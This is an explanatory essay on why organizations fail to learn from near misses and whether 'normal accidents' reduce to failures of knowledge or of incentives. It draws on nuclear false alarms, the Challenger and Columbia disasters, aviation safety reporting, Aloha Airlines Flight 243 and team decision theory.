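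The alarm came when Soviet leaders already feared an attack. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) describes a secret US report that concluded the United States may have inadvertently put relations on "a hair trigger" in 1983. The National Security Archive (2018), a research group at George Washington University, later published Soviet documents confirming that members of the Politburo, the armed forces and the intelligence services feared, to varying degrees, a Western first strike under cover of a NATO exercise. These fears make the reassuring reading harder to sustain, because Moscow could have seen a real threat in a US alert that Washington knew to be a mistake.

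Another incident from the Cuban crisis became widely known after Sagan wrote. While a US ship was dropping depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface, the submarine's officers reportedly considered firing a nuclear torpedo. One of them, Vasili Arkhipov, voted against it. Sagan had shown that US safeguards could fail without anyone in Washington noticing, and in this case Washington could not have intervened.

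Declassification has also added to the list of known US false alarms. On 3 October 1979, five weeks before the training tape incident, a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, misidentified an object from space as a submarine-launched missile, according to the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*. This was apparently the alarm that led the Pentagon to telephone Colonel William Odom, an aide to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. Odom told Brzezinski that it had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*.

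The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* retells a famous account in which Brzezinski was about to wake Carter with news of a Soviet attack when he learned that the warning was false. Newly available notes that Odom made at the time have raised doubts about whether the 3 a.m. call took place, and Brzezinski may have merged two separate alarms. Near misses known only from one person's memory deserve less weight than those recorded in a log.

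Accidents with the weapons themselves have continued into this century. In August 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear cruise missiles onto a B-52 and flew them to Louisiana. In *On the Brink*, a review in The American Scholar of a later book on nuclear accidents, Sagan explains that everyone assumed someone else had checked the missiles. The plane sat on runways for more than 24 hours without the usual armed guards, and its pilots did not know what they were carrying. The incident carried little risk of war, but it shows that basic controls could fail long after the Cold War alerts had ended.

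The count of known incidents is probably too low, since many records remain secret. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation also suspects that some events went unrecorded because the people involved wanted to avoid blame or protect their unit's reputation.

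## Why organizations learn too little from near misses

Organizations must record incidents to learn from them, but recording them is not enough to prevent an accident. Before the Three Mile Island accident, for example, a warning at Babcock & Wilcox stalled.

ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), a set of guidelines on industrial safety, divides learning into reporting, analysis, planning a correction, carrying it out and monitoring the result. An organization that skips any of these steps does not learn effectively. People must also notice that an event was a near miss before they can report it, and remember the lesson afterward. Learning from a near miss therefore involves roughly five tasks: noticing, reporting, interpreting, changing and remembering. If each task independently succeeds 80 percent of the time, an organization learns from only about a third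 of its near misses.

Each task can fail. The missile launch from Vandenberg during the Cuban crisis went smoothly, so senior officials did not notice it. People who expect punishment keep quiet. Investigators misinterpret incidents when they settle on a single "root cause", usually a broken part or a human error. Dulac and colleagues say this happens often. Changes stall when nobody takes charge of them. Organizations also forget. The psychologist James Reason (1997) observes that a bad accident can convert an organization to safety, but that such conversions are all too often short-lived.

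### Sagan's four obstacles

High reliability theorists expect good organizations to overcome these problems, partly by watching for weak signals of trouble, as *High reliability organizations* explains. Scott Sagan found that US nuclear commands often failed to do this and identified four obstacles: ambiguous feedback, blame, faulty reporting and secrecy.

A near miss gives ambiguous feedback because it is both a failure and a success. When officers cancel a false alarm after six minutes, they learn that the warning system can produce false alarms and that people can catch them. Commanders who like their procedures can sincerely emphasize the second lesson. This problem is made worse by timing because, as Marais (2005) points out in *A New Approach to Risk Analysis*, organizations measure performance over the short term but observe safety only indirectly, over the long term.

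Blame discourages reporting and also distorts the analysis. In September 1980, a 21-year-old repairman working on a Titan II missile near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a socket from his wrench. It fell about 70 feet and pierced the missile, which began to leak fuel. Two mechanics, Jeff Kennedy and David Livingston, went into the complex to try to stop the leak. Livingston switched on a fan, a spark ignited the vapor, and the explosion threw the nine-megaton warhead out of the silo. Livingston died of his injuries. According to Sagan's review in The American Scholar, the Air Force blamed him, saying nobody had ordered him to turn on the fan. Kennedy strongly disputed this. Even if the Air Force was right about the order, its explanation did not address why a dropped socket could destroy a missile.

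Incident reports are faulty partly because people fear blame, and those who know most about an incident are often the ones it would embarrass. Units also have reputations and budgets to protect. *Limits of safety* attributes the limits on learning to such parochial interests. After the Damascus explosion, the secretary of the Air Force told reporters that the Titan was "a perfectly safe system to operate".

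Secrecy keeps even accurate reports from the people who could use them. Militaries classify information to keep it from enemies, but classification also keeps it from other bases, independent critics and sometimes the engineers who designed the equipment.

### The Air Force and the engineers at Sandia

Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories were responsible for the safety of US nuclear weapons, but the Air Force handled many of the weapons. Drawing on the journalist Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2014) describes in *Accidents and the bomb* how far apart the two institutions were. Senior Air Force officers believed the weapons were safe and dismissed doubts as civilian nonsense. After a while, the Air Force no longer told Sandia about every accident.

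Sandia needed that information because the usual safety test left out an important danger. The test is whether a weapon is "one-point safe", meaning that setting off its conventional explosives at a single point will not cause a nuclear explosion. Most weapons pass easily, because a nuclear explosion requires the explosives to compress the core very evenly. But Sandia's engineers worried that in a burning bomber, solder might melt and connect the batteries to the firing circuit. The weapon would then detonate as designed, even if it was one-point safe. The engineers found this quite plausible in some weapons.

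The Air Force had the records of fires and crashes, and Sandia had the knowledge to interpret them, so neither could learn much alone. People within the classified system held mistaken beliefs about the accidents, which helps explain why official accounts of the same accident contradict each other.

Wellerstein compares this with a pattern that the sociologist Donald MacKenzie found in debates over missile accuracy and called the "certainty trough". The people who build a technology know its weaknesses and are fairly uncertain about it. Committed users are the most confident, because they see the final data but not the doubts and judgments behind them. Outsiders and supporters of rival technologies are the least confident. In nuclear safety, the most confident group also decided what to report.

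Sandia's engineers did eventually get safer designs into the arsenal, though slowly. One was a "strong-link/weak-link" device. The strong link keeps the firing circuit open until it receives a deliberate signal, and the weak link fails early in a fire, disabling the weapon. Senior Air Force officers and civilians often opposed such changes because they feared losing military readiness. Sagan credits the Damascus explosion and other accidents with helping to bring about these improvements.

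### The Challenger O-rings

At NASA, by contrast, everyone knew about the problem that destroyed *Challenger* and about the problem's history, the sociologist Diane Vaughan writes in *System Effects*. An explanation of the disaster has to show why the people in charge thought it was safe to fly.

Her answer is the normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a warning sign as ordinary because nothing bad has happened yet. The shuttle's designers had not expected hot gas to damage the O-rings in the booster joints. The table summarizes the main steps toward accepting this damage, as the presidential commission on the accident reported them in 1986.

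| Launch | What engineers found | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eroded a primary O-ring | Engineers suspected holes in the putty protecting the ring, and the next flight showed no erosion |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Calculations and tests suggested that the rings would still seal with even more erosion |
| January 1985 | Gas had passed the primary rings in two joints after unusually cold weather | Engineers suspected the cold but thought such weather unlikely to return soon |
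| April 1985 | A primary ring had failed and its backup was eroded | NASA imposed a restriction on launches, then waived it for each later flight |

Vaughan explains how each kind of evidence could reassure people. Some signals were mixed, because a flight with damage was often followed by one with less or none, and engineers thought they had fixed the problem. Others were weak, because the conditions seemed too unusual to recur. By 1985 damage was common enough to be routine, and engineers took the pattern as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as predicted, a belief that every safe landing strengthened.

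NASA had claimed a safety factor of three because the gas had eroded one ring by only a third of its radius. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, objected that the design allowed for no erosion, so any erosion meant that something was wrong.

The night before *Challenger*'s launch in January 1986, engineers at the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, recommended waiting until it was at least 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. NASA managers challenged the evidence, which included a gas leak at 75°F. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. The shuttle took off at about 36°F and broke up 73 seconds later, killing its crew of seven.

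The flight history contained stronger evidence than anyone presented that night. Of the 23 earlier flights whose boosters NASA had recovered, seven had damage in the joints between booster segments, including all four launched below 65°F. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven was about 0.4 percent. But the participants concentrated on flights with damage and left out the many warm flights without any, which made the pattern hard to see.

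### What Vaughan denies

Vaughan finds that NASA's managers and engineers followed the safety rules, and that this made them more confident because they believed they had done everything possible to make the mission safe. She rejects the popular explanation that managers knowingly broke the rules to keep to their schedule. NASA also stopped flights when it recognized a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine. If the agency had been willing to risk its crews to stay on schedule, it would have had the same reason to ignore the duct.

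Diane Vaughan does not deny that the schedule mattered. NASA depended on Congress for money each year and had to show results. Over time, its engineers came to regard cost and deadlines as a normal part of technical work. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary of her 1996 book on the accident, says that she also examined how culture affected the way people treated unwelcome results and how knowledge was scattered among separate groups.

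Vaughan calls this scattering "structural secrecy". The way an organization divides its work keeps people from seeing how serious a problem is, even when nobody hides anything. Before each launch, NASA held a four-level Flight Readiness Review, which was open to all and deliberately adversarial. But each level depended on analysis from the engineers below, so the reviewers were less independent than they looked, and a mistake in the original analysis could pass through all four levels.

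Her account fits the years of gradual acceptance better than the final night. The presidential commission thought people took growing risks apparently "because they got away with it the last time". By January 1986, managers had repeatedly waived a formal restriction on launches and had heard engineers object to this launch, so they had reason to doubt it was safe, even if they still believed it was.

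### Columbia

Seventeen years later, NASA lost *Columbia* after another long series of incidents that had seemed harmless. The shuttle's designers had required that no debris strike the vehicle during launch, yet foam insulation from the external fuel tank hit it on the first flight in 1981 and on many later ones. As crews kept returning safely, engineers began to treat the damage as a maintenance problem.

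In October 2002, two flights before *Columbia*'s last, a large piece of foam dented one of the boosters. Managers ordered a study but let flights continue while it was unfinished. In January 2003 another large piece struck *Columbia*'s left wing, and managers dismissed it as another routine strike. The wing failed during reentry and all seven astronauts died. A few days later, the shuttle program manager told reporters, "We were comfortable with it," as he held up a piece of foam of about the same size.

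NASA made many changes after *Challenger*, including tracking recurring faults, bringing astronauts into management and letting engineers take part in launch reviews at every level. But the new safety office did not get the authority that the commission had recommended, and the safety offices at NASA's centers still depended for funding on the programs they were supposed to check. Budget cuts later reduced the safety staff again, and the 87 successful missions between *Challenger* and *Columbia* made the cuts look reasonable.

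The belief that NASA had changed also hindered learning. Vaughan reports that many people at the agency saw no parallel to *Challenger*, even while investigators were pointing out similarities, because they thought the reforms had made NASA a completely different organization.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board agreed with Vaughan's explanation, but its agreement is not independent confirmation, because she worked on the board's staff and, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), largely wrote the chapter that compares the accidents. She also warns that hindsight hides what the earlier reforms achieved, because nobody can count the accidents they prevented. Two disasters show that normalization can happen, but not how often organizations accept an anomaly that really is harmless.

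### Experiments and statistics

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people interpret near misses in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). Participants, including students and NASA staff, read about a manager in charge of an unmanned spacecraft who had skipped an investigation of a possible design flaw and gone ahead without a colleague's review. Everyone read about the same decisions, but in one version the mission succeeded, in another the flaw caused a problem that the spacecraft survived only because of its lucky position relative to the sun, and in the third the flaw destroyed the mission.

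Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both much higher than the one who failed. The manager's decisions were identical in every version, so the difference in ratings came from the outcome.

In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a simulated Mars rover through weather that might damage it. Those who knew the rover had come through similar conditions before were more willing to drive, even though the forecast gave both groups the same odds. The results match what NASA did with its O-rings, although these decisions were hypothetical and an engineer with a crew's lives at stake might be more careful.

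Recording a near miss as a success discards evidence of danger. Suppose an engineer thinks a joint is equally likely to be sound or flawed. A sound joint is damaged on 2 percent of flights, and the damage destroys the vehicle in 1 percent of those cases. A flawed joint is damaged on 20 percent of flights, and the damage destroys the vehicle in 20 percent of those cases. The vehicle now returns safely with a damaged joint. An engineer who records only the safe return will lower the estimated probability of a flaw from 50 percent to 49 percent. One who also takes the damage into account should raise it to 89 percent.

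Real organizations do seem to learn more from failure than from success. In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai analyzed orbital rocket launches from 1957 onward to see how each organization's earlier successes and failures affected its later results. They found that organizations learned more effectively from failures and that the knowledge gained from them lasted longer. An organization that counts its near misses as successes is therefore likely to learn less from them. The study is observational, so some of the improvement after failures may have had other causes. For example, an unusually bad run tends to be followed by a better one even if nobody learns from it.

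Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley then studied near misses directly in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016). They used data on US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and compared each airline with itself over time, so that permanent differences between airlines would not affect the result. Airlines had fewer accidents after their own accidents and after those of other airlines. They also improved after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after those that gave no clear warning of serious danger, which most resembled the early O-ring erosion.

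### Confidential reporting in aviation

Aviation is the best example of an industry that learns from near misses, but it has not always done so. In 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. Six weeks later, in December, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

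The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded by inviting pilots and controllers to report their mistakes. Few trusted the agency, because it could take away their licenses. In 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports and created the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The system's analysts can call whoever filed a report for more detail, then remove everything that identifies the person. They send warnings to the people who can fix the problem and publish lessons for other crews.

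A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. It gives pilots an incentive to report and removes the fear of blame in the cases where the most information would be lost if they stayed silent. Pilots also have a strong personal reason to want the hazards fixed, since they are on board.

Flying itself also makes near misses easier to learn from. Bennett, writing on how to assess the risk of nuclear war, notes that studying incidents has worked well in airline safety and anesthesia. Near misses in those fields are frequent and easy to identify, and few people are trying to cause a disaster. With thousands of flights every day, an analyst can see that the same confusing chart or runway sign has misled many crews.

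In *Learning from Incidents*, Cooke (2003) argues that encouraging more reports can start a cycle of continuous improvement and reduce the risk of disaster. This is plausible if somebody can analyze all the reports, but Perrow doubted that anyone could for US nuclear plants. Voluntary reports cannot show how common a problem is, because people choose what to report. Flying has become safer during the decades of confidential reporting, but better aircraft and training also contributed, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the reporting.

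### When nobody is left to learn

An airline can check its interpretation of near misses against accidents. If several crews report a confusing approach and a plane later crashes on it, investigators know that the reports were serious, and the rest of the industry can respond. There is no such check for a catastrophe that kills everyone or destroys the institutions that would investigate it. The only data from experience are then near misses and smaller accidents, and nobody can confirm which of them came close to catastrophe.

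Bennett considers the use of nuclear weapons perhaps the hardest potential disaster to study. Severe crises are rare, governments keep the details secret, and a nuclear attack may be deliberate. The historian Campbell Craig observes in *Testing Organisation Man* that an accidental nuclear war that proved Perrow's theory right might leave nobody alive to notice. A confidential reporting system could help within one country's forces, but the most important near misses involve two hostile states, each with a reason to hide its weaknesses from the other.

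States can still learn from a near miss when it frightens them enough. After the Cuban crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a direct line of communication and tightened control over their weapons. But Craig expects discipline and funding to decline as the sense of danger fades. The confrontation itself had frightened leaders, who had watched it for thirteen days. They were much less likely to learn from the wrong alarm at Volk Field or the test launch from Vandenberg, and Sagan was still piecing such incidents together from the archives three decades later.

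## Whether normal accidents are failures of knowledge

An organization that learns too little from its near misses lacks knowledge it could have used. This suggests an objection to Perrow's theory, that a normal accident may simply be a disaster caused by ignorance, in a system so complicated that the ignorance is excusable. If so, structure is not a separate cause, and the remedy is better knowledge.

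The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. In a normal accident, several failures interact in a way that the designers and operators did not anticipate.
2. If they had anticipated the interaction, they would have prevented it.
3. Therefore, their ignorance of the interaction caused the accident.

The first premise is true by definition, but it doesn't specify who must be surprised. Engineers at the manufacturer of the Three Mile Island reactor had foreseen the most dangerous part of the accident sequence, but the operators had not. Very few accidents would count as normal accidents if they had to surprise everyone, but if they only have to surprise the people in charge at the time, someone else may already have the missing knowledge.

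The second premise is too broad, because it attributes almost any disaster that people with complete foresight could prevent to ignorance. Suppose a manager postpones relining a rusty tank to protect his bonus. He would empty the tank if he knew when it would explode, so the premise attributes the explosion to ignorance, even though he knows about the rust and is risking other people's lives. The intervention test therefore counts only knowledge that people could have obtained beforehand with reasonable effort and expense.

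Foreseeing an accident also does not guarantee that it can be prevented. Downer (2010) remarks in *Anatomy of a Disaster* that engineers could have prevented the sequence at Three Mile Island with a near-perfect, ten-million-dollar safety valve, but could not have given every component the same treatment. Someone with a complete list of a plant's dangerous combinations might not have the money to remove them all.

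Anyone who accepts Perrow's theory knows that some unexpected interaction will eventually occur in a complex plant, but not which valve to watch. This knowledge only supports general precautions that change how the system is arranged, such as adding slack or removing connections.

### Facts nobody has found

Whether more knowledge is the remedy depends on why people lacked it. In the simplest case, nobody has discovered the relevant fact, but somebody could.

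*On Ignorance and Apocalypse* (Downer 2019) describes a possible example from the 1990s. A German biotech company altered a common bacterium so that it would turn plant waste into alcohol. Farmers were supposed to sell the alcohol and use the leftover sludge as fertilizer. Researchers in Oregon added sludge containing the live bacteria to soil where wheat was growing, and the plants died within two weeks. The US Environmental Protection Agency's initial tests had used sterile soil, which lacked the organisms the bacterium interacted with.

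The lead researcher, Elaine Ingham, later suggested that field trials could have spread the bacterium around the world and ruined crops. Other scientists disputed her account, and she withdrew a claim that the agency had formally approved such trials. Her fears may have been exaggerated, but the experiment had revealed a danger that tests in sterile soil could not detect. More knowledge was clearly the remedy, and it was inexpensive to obtain.

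### Facts known in pieces

Sometimes people have all the relevant facts, but nobody puts them together. The British sociologist Barry Turner studied this problem before Perrow wrote about accidents. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, Turner (1976) examined public inquiries into three disasters and treated the disasters as large-scale failures of intelligence, meaning the gathering and use of information. He developed the idea in his book *Man-made Disasters* (1978).

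Turner thought that disasters develop over a long "incubation period". *Barry Turner*, a retrospective on his work, explains that an organization starts with accepted beliefs about its hazards and takes precautions that match those beliefs. Events that contradict the beliefs then accumulate, sometimes for years, but people overlook or misunderstand them. They may be distracted by a more obvious problem, dismiss complaints from outsiders or be reluctant to fear the worst. They may also fail to comply with regulations, which are sometimes out of date or unknown to them. Eventually an incident combines with the accumulated problems and sets off the disaster, after which people revise their beliefs.

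One of the disasters he studied was at Aberfan in South Wales, where in 1966 a heap of coal waste slid down a mountainside onto a school and killed 144 people, 116 of them children. The inquiry had to work out the responsibilities of the National Coal Board, the miners' union, the local council, the mines inspectorate and several other bodies. People in these organizations generally believed that mining was dangerous for other reasons and that waste heaps were harmless.

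Turner used the phrase "variable disjunction of information" for situations in which several parties handle a problem but cannot all obtain the same information (Howd, 2018, *Disaster equals energy plus misinformation*). New Zealand's Pike River coal mine, where an explosion killed 29 people in 2010, shows how this can happen inside a single company. Workers reported many concerns, but the company had no process for sorting the reports and passing them to a manager who could act. Many of the reports went in the trash, and a Royal Commission later analyzed 1,083 of those that remained.

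More research at Pike River might only have produced more warnings that went unheeded. The company needed a way to get information from the people who noticed problems to the people who could fix them. That is a change in how the company was organized, even though its purpose is to spread knowledge. Choo (2008), in *Organizational Disasters*, similarly lists "structural impediment" among three information problems that keep organizations from recognizing warnings.

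Turner also suggested why such routes are so often missing. He wrote that organizations coordinate their work by persuading decision-makers to "all neglect the same kinds of consideration". A manager who tried to consider everything would never finish, and colleagues who each considered different things would find it hard to agree. If he is right, a reorganization can draw attention to a neglected hazard, but it will probably lead people to neglect something else.

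Perrow pointed out a weakness in Turner's evidence. Inquiries examine systems that failed and leave out similar systems that did not. Suppose that 90 percent of mines that later explode have a pile of unread warnings, but so do 60 percent of mines that never explode. If 1 percent of all mines explode, finding such a pile raises the chance of an explosion only to about 1.5 percent. An inspector could not have used the warnings to decide which mine to close, even though they look decisive after a disaster.

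The two sociologists also disagreed about chance. Turner thought a series of random events was very unlikely to cause a large disaster on its own, because a disaster needs time, resources and organization to develop. Perrow thought a few small failures could be enough if they happened to coincide in the wrong kind of system.

### Facts that arrive too late

In a tightly coupled system, operators may learn what they need to know too late to use it. Suppose that at the plant where a cooling pump failed while the backup pump's circuit was off for maintenance, the operators needed ten minutes to find the fault but the tank exploded after six. Nobody studying the plant a year earlier could have known that the circuit would be off that night. Engineers could have foreseen that a pump might fail while its backup was off, but the operators still had to find out that this had happened.

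A better instrument might let the operators find the fault in five minutes, or a water jacket around the tank might slow the heating enough to give them twelve minutes. Either change would prevent the explosion, so under the intervention test, lack of knowledge and lack of slack are both causes.

The water jacket is the more general remedy, however. The instrument helps only with faults that engineers thought of in advance and designed it to detect. The water jacket gives the operators extra time whatever causes the overheating, including faults that nobody has imagined. It could leak, and it doesn't help with a fault that takes fifteen minutes to find, but its designers need to know much less about how accidents might begin.

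### Downer's epistemic accidents

John Downer makes the strongest case for reducing normal accidents to ignorance. He argues that ignorance can produce unavoidable accidents even without complexity or tight coupling. If he is right, an accident that careful people could not have avoided was not necessarily caused by the system's structure.

In April 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 was flying between two Hawaiian islands at 24,000 feet when an 18-foot section of its fuselage tore away. A flight attendant was swept out and died, but the pilots landed the plane. Boeing had designed the aircraft to survive a tear in its metal skin. Strips of metal divided the skin into panels ten inches square. A crack was meant to turn when it reached a strip, so that one panel would flap open and release the air pressure safely. The design allowed for cracks up to 40 inches long.

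Engineers knew that tiny cracks could form around rivets, but they believed such cracks grew slowly enough for inspectors to find them. On the Aloha aircraft, many tiny cracks along a row of rivets suddenly joined into one longer than 40 inches, and the metal strips could not stop it.

To test the design, Boeing pressurized and depressurized half of a fuselage 150,000 times, twice as many cycles as it expected in an aircraft's working life, and found no major cracks. It also drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurized section, and the skin flapped open as intended. But the test fuselage was new, properly glued and kept in a dry laboratory. The Aloha aircraft was nineteen years old and imperfectly glued, and it flew in warm, salty air that had corroded the metal.

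Downer uses the term "epistemic accident" for an accident that occurs because a technological assumption turns out to be false even though there were good reasons to believe it. Such accidents are possible because every test differs from real use in countless ways, and engineers have to judge which differences matter using theories that may be wrong. They could check that judgment with another test, but they would have to make similar assumptions about that test.

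An epistemic accident can involve only one failure. Downer classes Aloha as a component failure accident, because one part failed from a single kind of damage. Perrow thought that competent organizations could in principle prevent such accidents, and Downer thinks he was wrong about this.

Whether Boeing's ignorance was reasonable is debatable. The aviation industry already knew that some early 737s had manufacturing flaws that made cracking more likely, so testing a badly glued fuselage in salty air was not an outlandish idea. Boeing did retest an old aircraft, but it was properly glued and had not flown in Hawaii. US investigators blamed the airline's maintenance, and the airline replied that it had followed the rules.

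Downer also regards the 2011 Fukushima disaster as at least partly epistemic. The plant's designers relied on the best seismology of their time, which underestimated the earthquakes and tsunamis that could occur there. Regulators checked the flood defenses using the same assumptions, so they could not find the error. But he concedes that seismologists may have known better by 2011. This weakens the case, because a mistake that was excusable when engineers designed the plant may not have been excusable decades later.

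Downer does not think his argument depends on any one example. He reasons that some accidents result from false beliefs and that even the best-supported beliefs are uncertain, so epistemic accidents must exist. These premises show only that such accidents can happen, not that they do or how often. An accident caused by a hidden flaw is not always epistemic. In *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer treated the January 2024 door-plug blowout on an Alaska Airlines 737 as the result of a simple and preventable manufacturing or maintenance error.

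Someone who thinks normal accidents reduce to failures of knowledge could extend Downer's idea of epistemic accidents to Perrow's cases. Engineers test parts separately or in a limited number of combinations, then assume that the whole system will behave as the tests suggest. A normal accident shows that this assumption was wrong, so it could count as an epistemic accident caused by a false belief about how parts interact. The boundary between the two kinds is already uncertain, because Perrow called some accidents involving a faulty DC-10 cargo door normal and Downer classes them as epistemic.

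Downer distinguishes epistemic accidents, which he traces to the limits of knowledge, from normal accidents, which he traces to "structure and probability". The distinction affects what people can learn from an accident. If, for example, one unknown flaw gives an aircraft design a 1 percent chance of an accident each year, engineers can remove the whole risk by fixing the flaw after an accident reveals it. If the same 1 percent is spread equally over 1,000 combinations of small failures, fixing the combination that caused the first accident reduces the yearly risk only to 0.999 percent.

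Engineers changed their understanding of metal fatigue after the Aloha accident, and as of 2010 no similar accident had followed. In *Rational Accidents*, Downer uses civil aviation's remarkable achievements to explain the difficulties of other dangerous technologies. His earlier work credits those achievements to decades of flying similar aircraft and investigating the crashes, but a new kind of reactor has no comparable history.

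Downer's contrast is probably too sharp. He writes that the exact sequence at Three Mile Island might never recur in ten thousand years of operation, but the most important part of it had already happened at Davis-Besse eighteen months earlier. Some combinations are evidently much more likely than others, and investigators can reduce the risk substantially by finding the likely ones.

### Same knowledge, different arrangement

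The best formal argument against reducing normal accidents to failures of knowledge comes from economics. In *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972), Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner studied groups whose members share a goal but have different information and control different actions. Members have no reason to mislead each other or neglect their work, so bad incentives cannot explain a poor result, and the remaining question is who should know what and who should decide.

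Suppose two operators run a plant. Each day there is a 10 percent chance that a pump has failed, which only one operator can see, and an independent 10 percent chance that a valve has jammed, which only the other can see. The plant explodes only if both happen, and an explosion is as bad as losing 20 days of production. If the operators cannot talk, their best plan is for just one of them to shut the plant for the day whenever that operator sees a fault. They then lose one day of production in ten. If they can talk, they need to shut the plant only when both faults occur, which is one day in a hundred. If the plant would explode before they finished talking, they again lose one day in ten.

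A critic can answer that a conversation works by giving each operator more knowledge. A cleaner example would change how the operators are organized without telling them anything new. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) suggests one. It compares organizations whose members sometimes approve bad projects and reject good ones, and finds that the arrangement of members critically affects how their errors combine.

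The table compares approval rules for two hypothetical reviewers who each approve 90 percent of safe designs and 10 percent of dangerous ones, and whose mistakes are independent. It also includes rules for larger panels of equally skilled reviewers.

| Rule | Good designs approved | Bad designs approved |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 90% | 10% |
| Both of two must approve | 81% | 1% |
| Either of two can approve | 99% | 19% |
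| Two of three must approve | 97.2% | 2.8% |
| Three of five must approve | 99.1% | 0.9% |

The same two reviewers, with the same skill and goal, approve nineteen times as many bad designs when either can approve a design as when both must. If a bad design can cause a disaster, the choice of rule could decide whether one occurs. Improving the reviewers would help less than changing the rule. When either can approve a design, halving both of their error rates reduces the share of bad designs approved from 19 percent to about 10 percent. Requiring both to approve, without changing their error rates, reduces it to 1 percent, but they also reject many more good designs.

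The rules for two reviewers lead to different decisions only when the reviewers disagree, which happens with 18 percent of good designs and 18 percent of bad ones. Because the rates are equal, a disagreement gives no evidence about whether a design is good. The rule determines what the organization does when it does not know, so two equally ignorant organizations can have very different safety records.

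The arrangement matters only because reviewers make mistakes, since perfect reviewers would reach the same results under any of these rules. But the harm from a given level of ignorance still depends on the arrangement. An organization may also fail to use the best rule even when its members know it, because they still need someone with the authority and money to adopt it.

Adding people can compensate for a great deal of ignorance. According to *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), an earlier paper from the same research program, enough decision-makers, suitably arranged, can reach perfect decisions however fallible they are, as long as their choices are better than random. The obstacle is the cost of adding so many people, and Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations*, notes that a similar theorem about building reliable machines from unreliable parts requires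 an infinite number of parts. A larger panel also will not prevent common-mode failures, such as a faulty drawing that misleads every reviewer.

The example refutes the general claim that people's knowledge and goals determine how safe an organization will be. It does not show that normal accidents are common, or even that they occur, because it contains no surprising interactions or time pressure. It also leaves out shirking.

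### Are limits on calculation a form of ignorance?

The supporter of the reduction can also reply by widening the meaning of ignorance. People have bounded rationality, so they may have all the relevant facts and still fail to work out what follows from them. A chess player can see the whole board and knows all the rules but usually cannot calculate the best move. Similarly, an engineer may have a complete wiring diagram and not realize what two faults would do together. If this counts as ignorance, an engineer with unlimited time and computing power could remove much of it.

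A failure to calculate can reasonably be called a failure of knowledge, just as we say that a chess player doesn't know the best move. But how much people would have to calculate depends on how they arrange the system. A plant with 60 parts, each either working or broken, has about 1.15 × 10^18 possible combinations, and a computer checking a million of them every second would need more than 36,000 years. If engineers divide the plant into six groups of ten parts, and no group can affect another, each group has 1,024 combinations. The computer then has only 6,144 to check and finishes in less than a hundredth of a second.

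Real engineers do not have to check every combination separately, and they can rarely isolate groups of parts completely. Still, the example shows that a change in structure can make an impossible calculation easy, even if the engineers are no more capable than before. Structure remains part of the explanation even if we call the original problem ignorance, because the connections between the parts made the calculation impossible.

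Part of the dispute is about how to define ignorance. Perrow can accept that most normal accidents involve ignorance in the wide sense, but many do not if the term covers only facts that people could have obtained with reasonable effort. The substantive question is whether it is cheaper and more dependable to find the dangerous interactions in a particular system or to rearrange the system so that fewer of them are possible.

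Whether normal accidents are failures of knowledge also affects how much the growth of knowledge can reduce catastrophic risk in the long run. Suppose that every decade engineers find and remove half of the dangerous interactions in a system. If growing complexity doubles the number of dangerous interactions over the same period, the risk does not fall. For knowledge to make the system safer, engineers must find and remove dangerous interactions faster than the system acquires new ones, or use what they know to make it simpler.

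## Whether normal accidents are failures of incentives

Engineers often know how to make a hazardous system simpler or slower, but its owners have to pay for the change. This suggests another way to explain normal accidents without a separate structural cause. If someone chose tight coupling because it was profitable, and other people bear most of the risk, then bad incentives caused the accident through that choice, even if everyone on duty did their best.

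Perrow supplied some of the evidence for this view. In his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, he compares Canadian reactors, which were reportedly more forgiving but far less efficient, with the design that US utilities adopted from the nuclear navy. The navy's reactors were smaller and did not have to produce a huge, continuous output. The utilities enlarged the design to achieve economies of scale, and in Perrow's view this made it unsafe.

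Suppose a looser design would reduce the yearly chance of an accident from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, and an accident would do $1 billion of harm, of which the owner would pay a fifth. The looser design then prevents an average of $9 million of harm a year but saves the owner only $1.8 million. If the design costs $4 million a year, a selfish owner will reject it, although society would gain. A law that made the owner pay for all the harm would change the decision.

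But if the looser design cost $20 million a year, even an owner who paid for everything would keep the tight one. If an accident then happened, misaligned incentives would not have caused it, because the owner's interests matched everyone else's. A critic who blames incentives therefore has to show that tight coupling was profitable, that it was profitable at other people's expense, and that the owner knew about the risk. Some kinds of tight coupling are also not a choice. Nuclear fuel, for example, keeps producing heat after a shutdown no matter who owns the reactor.

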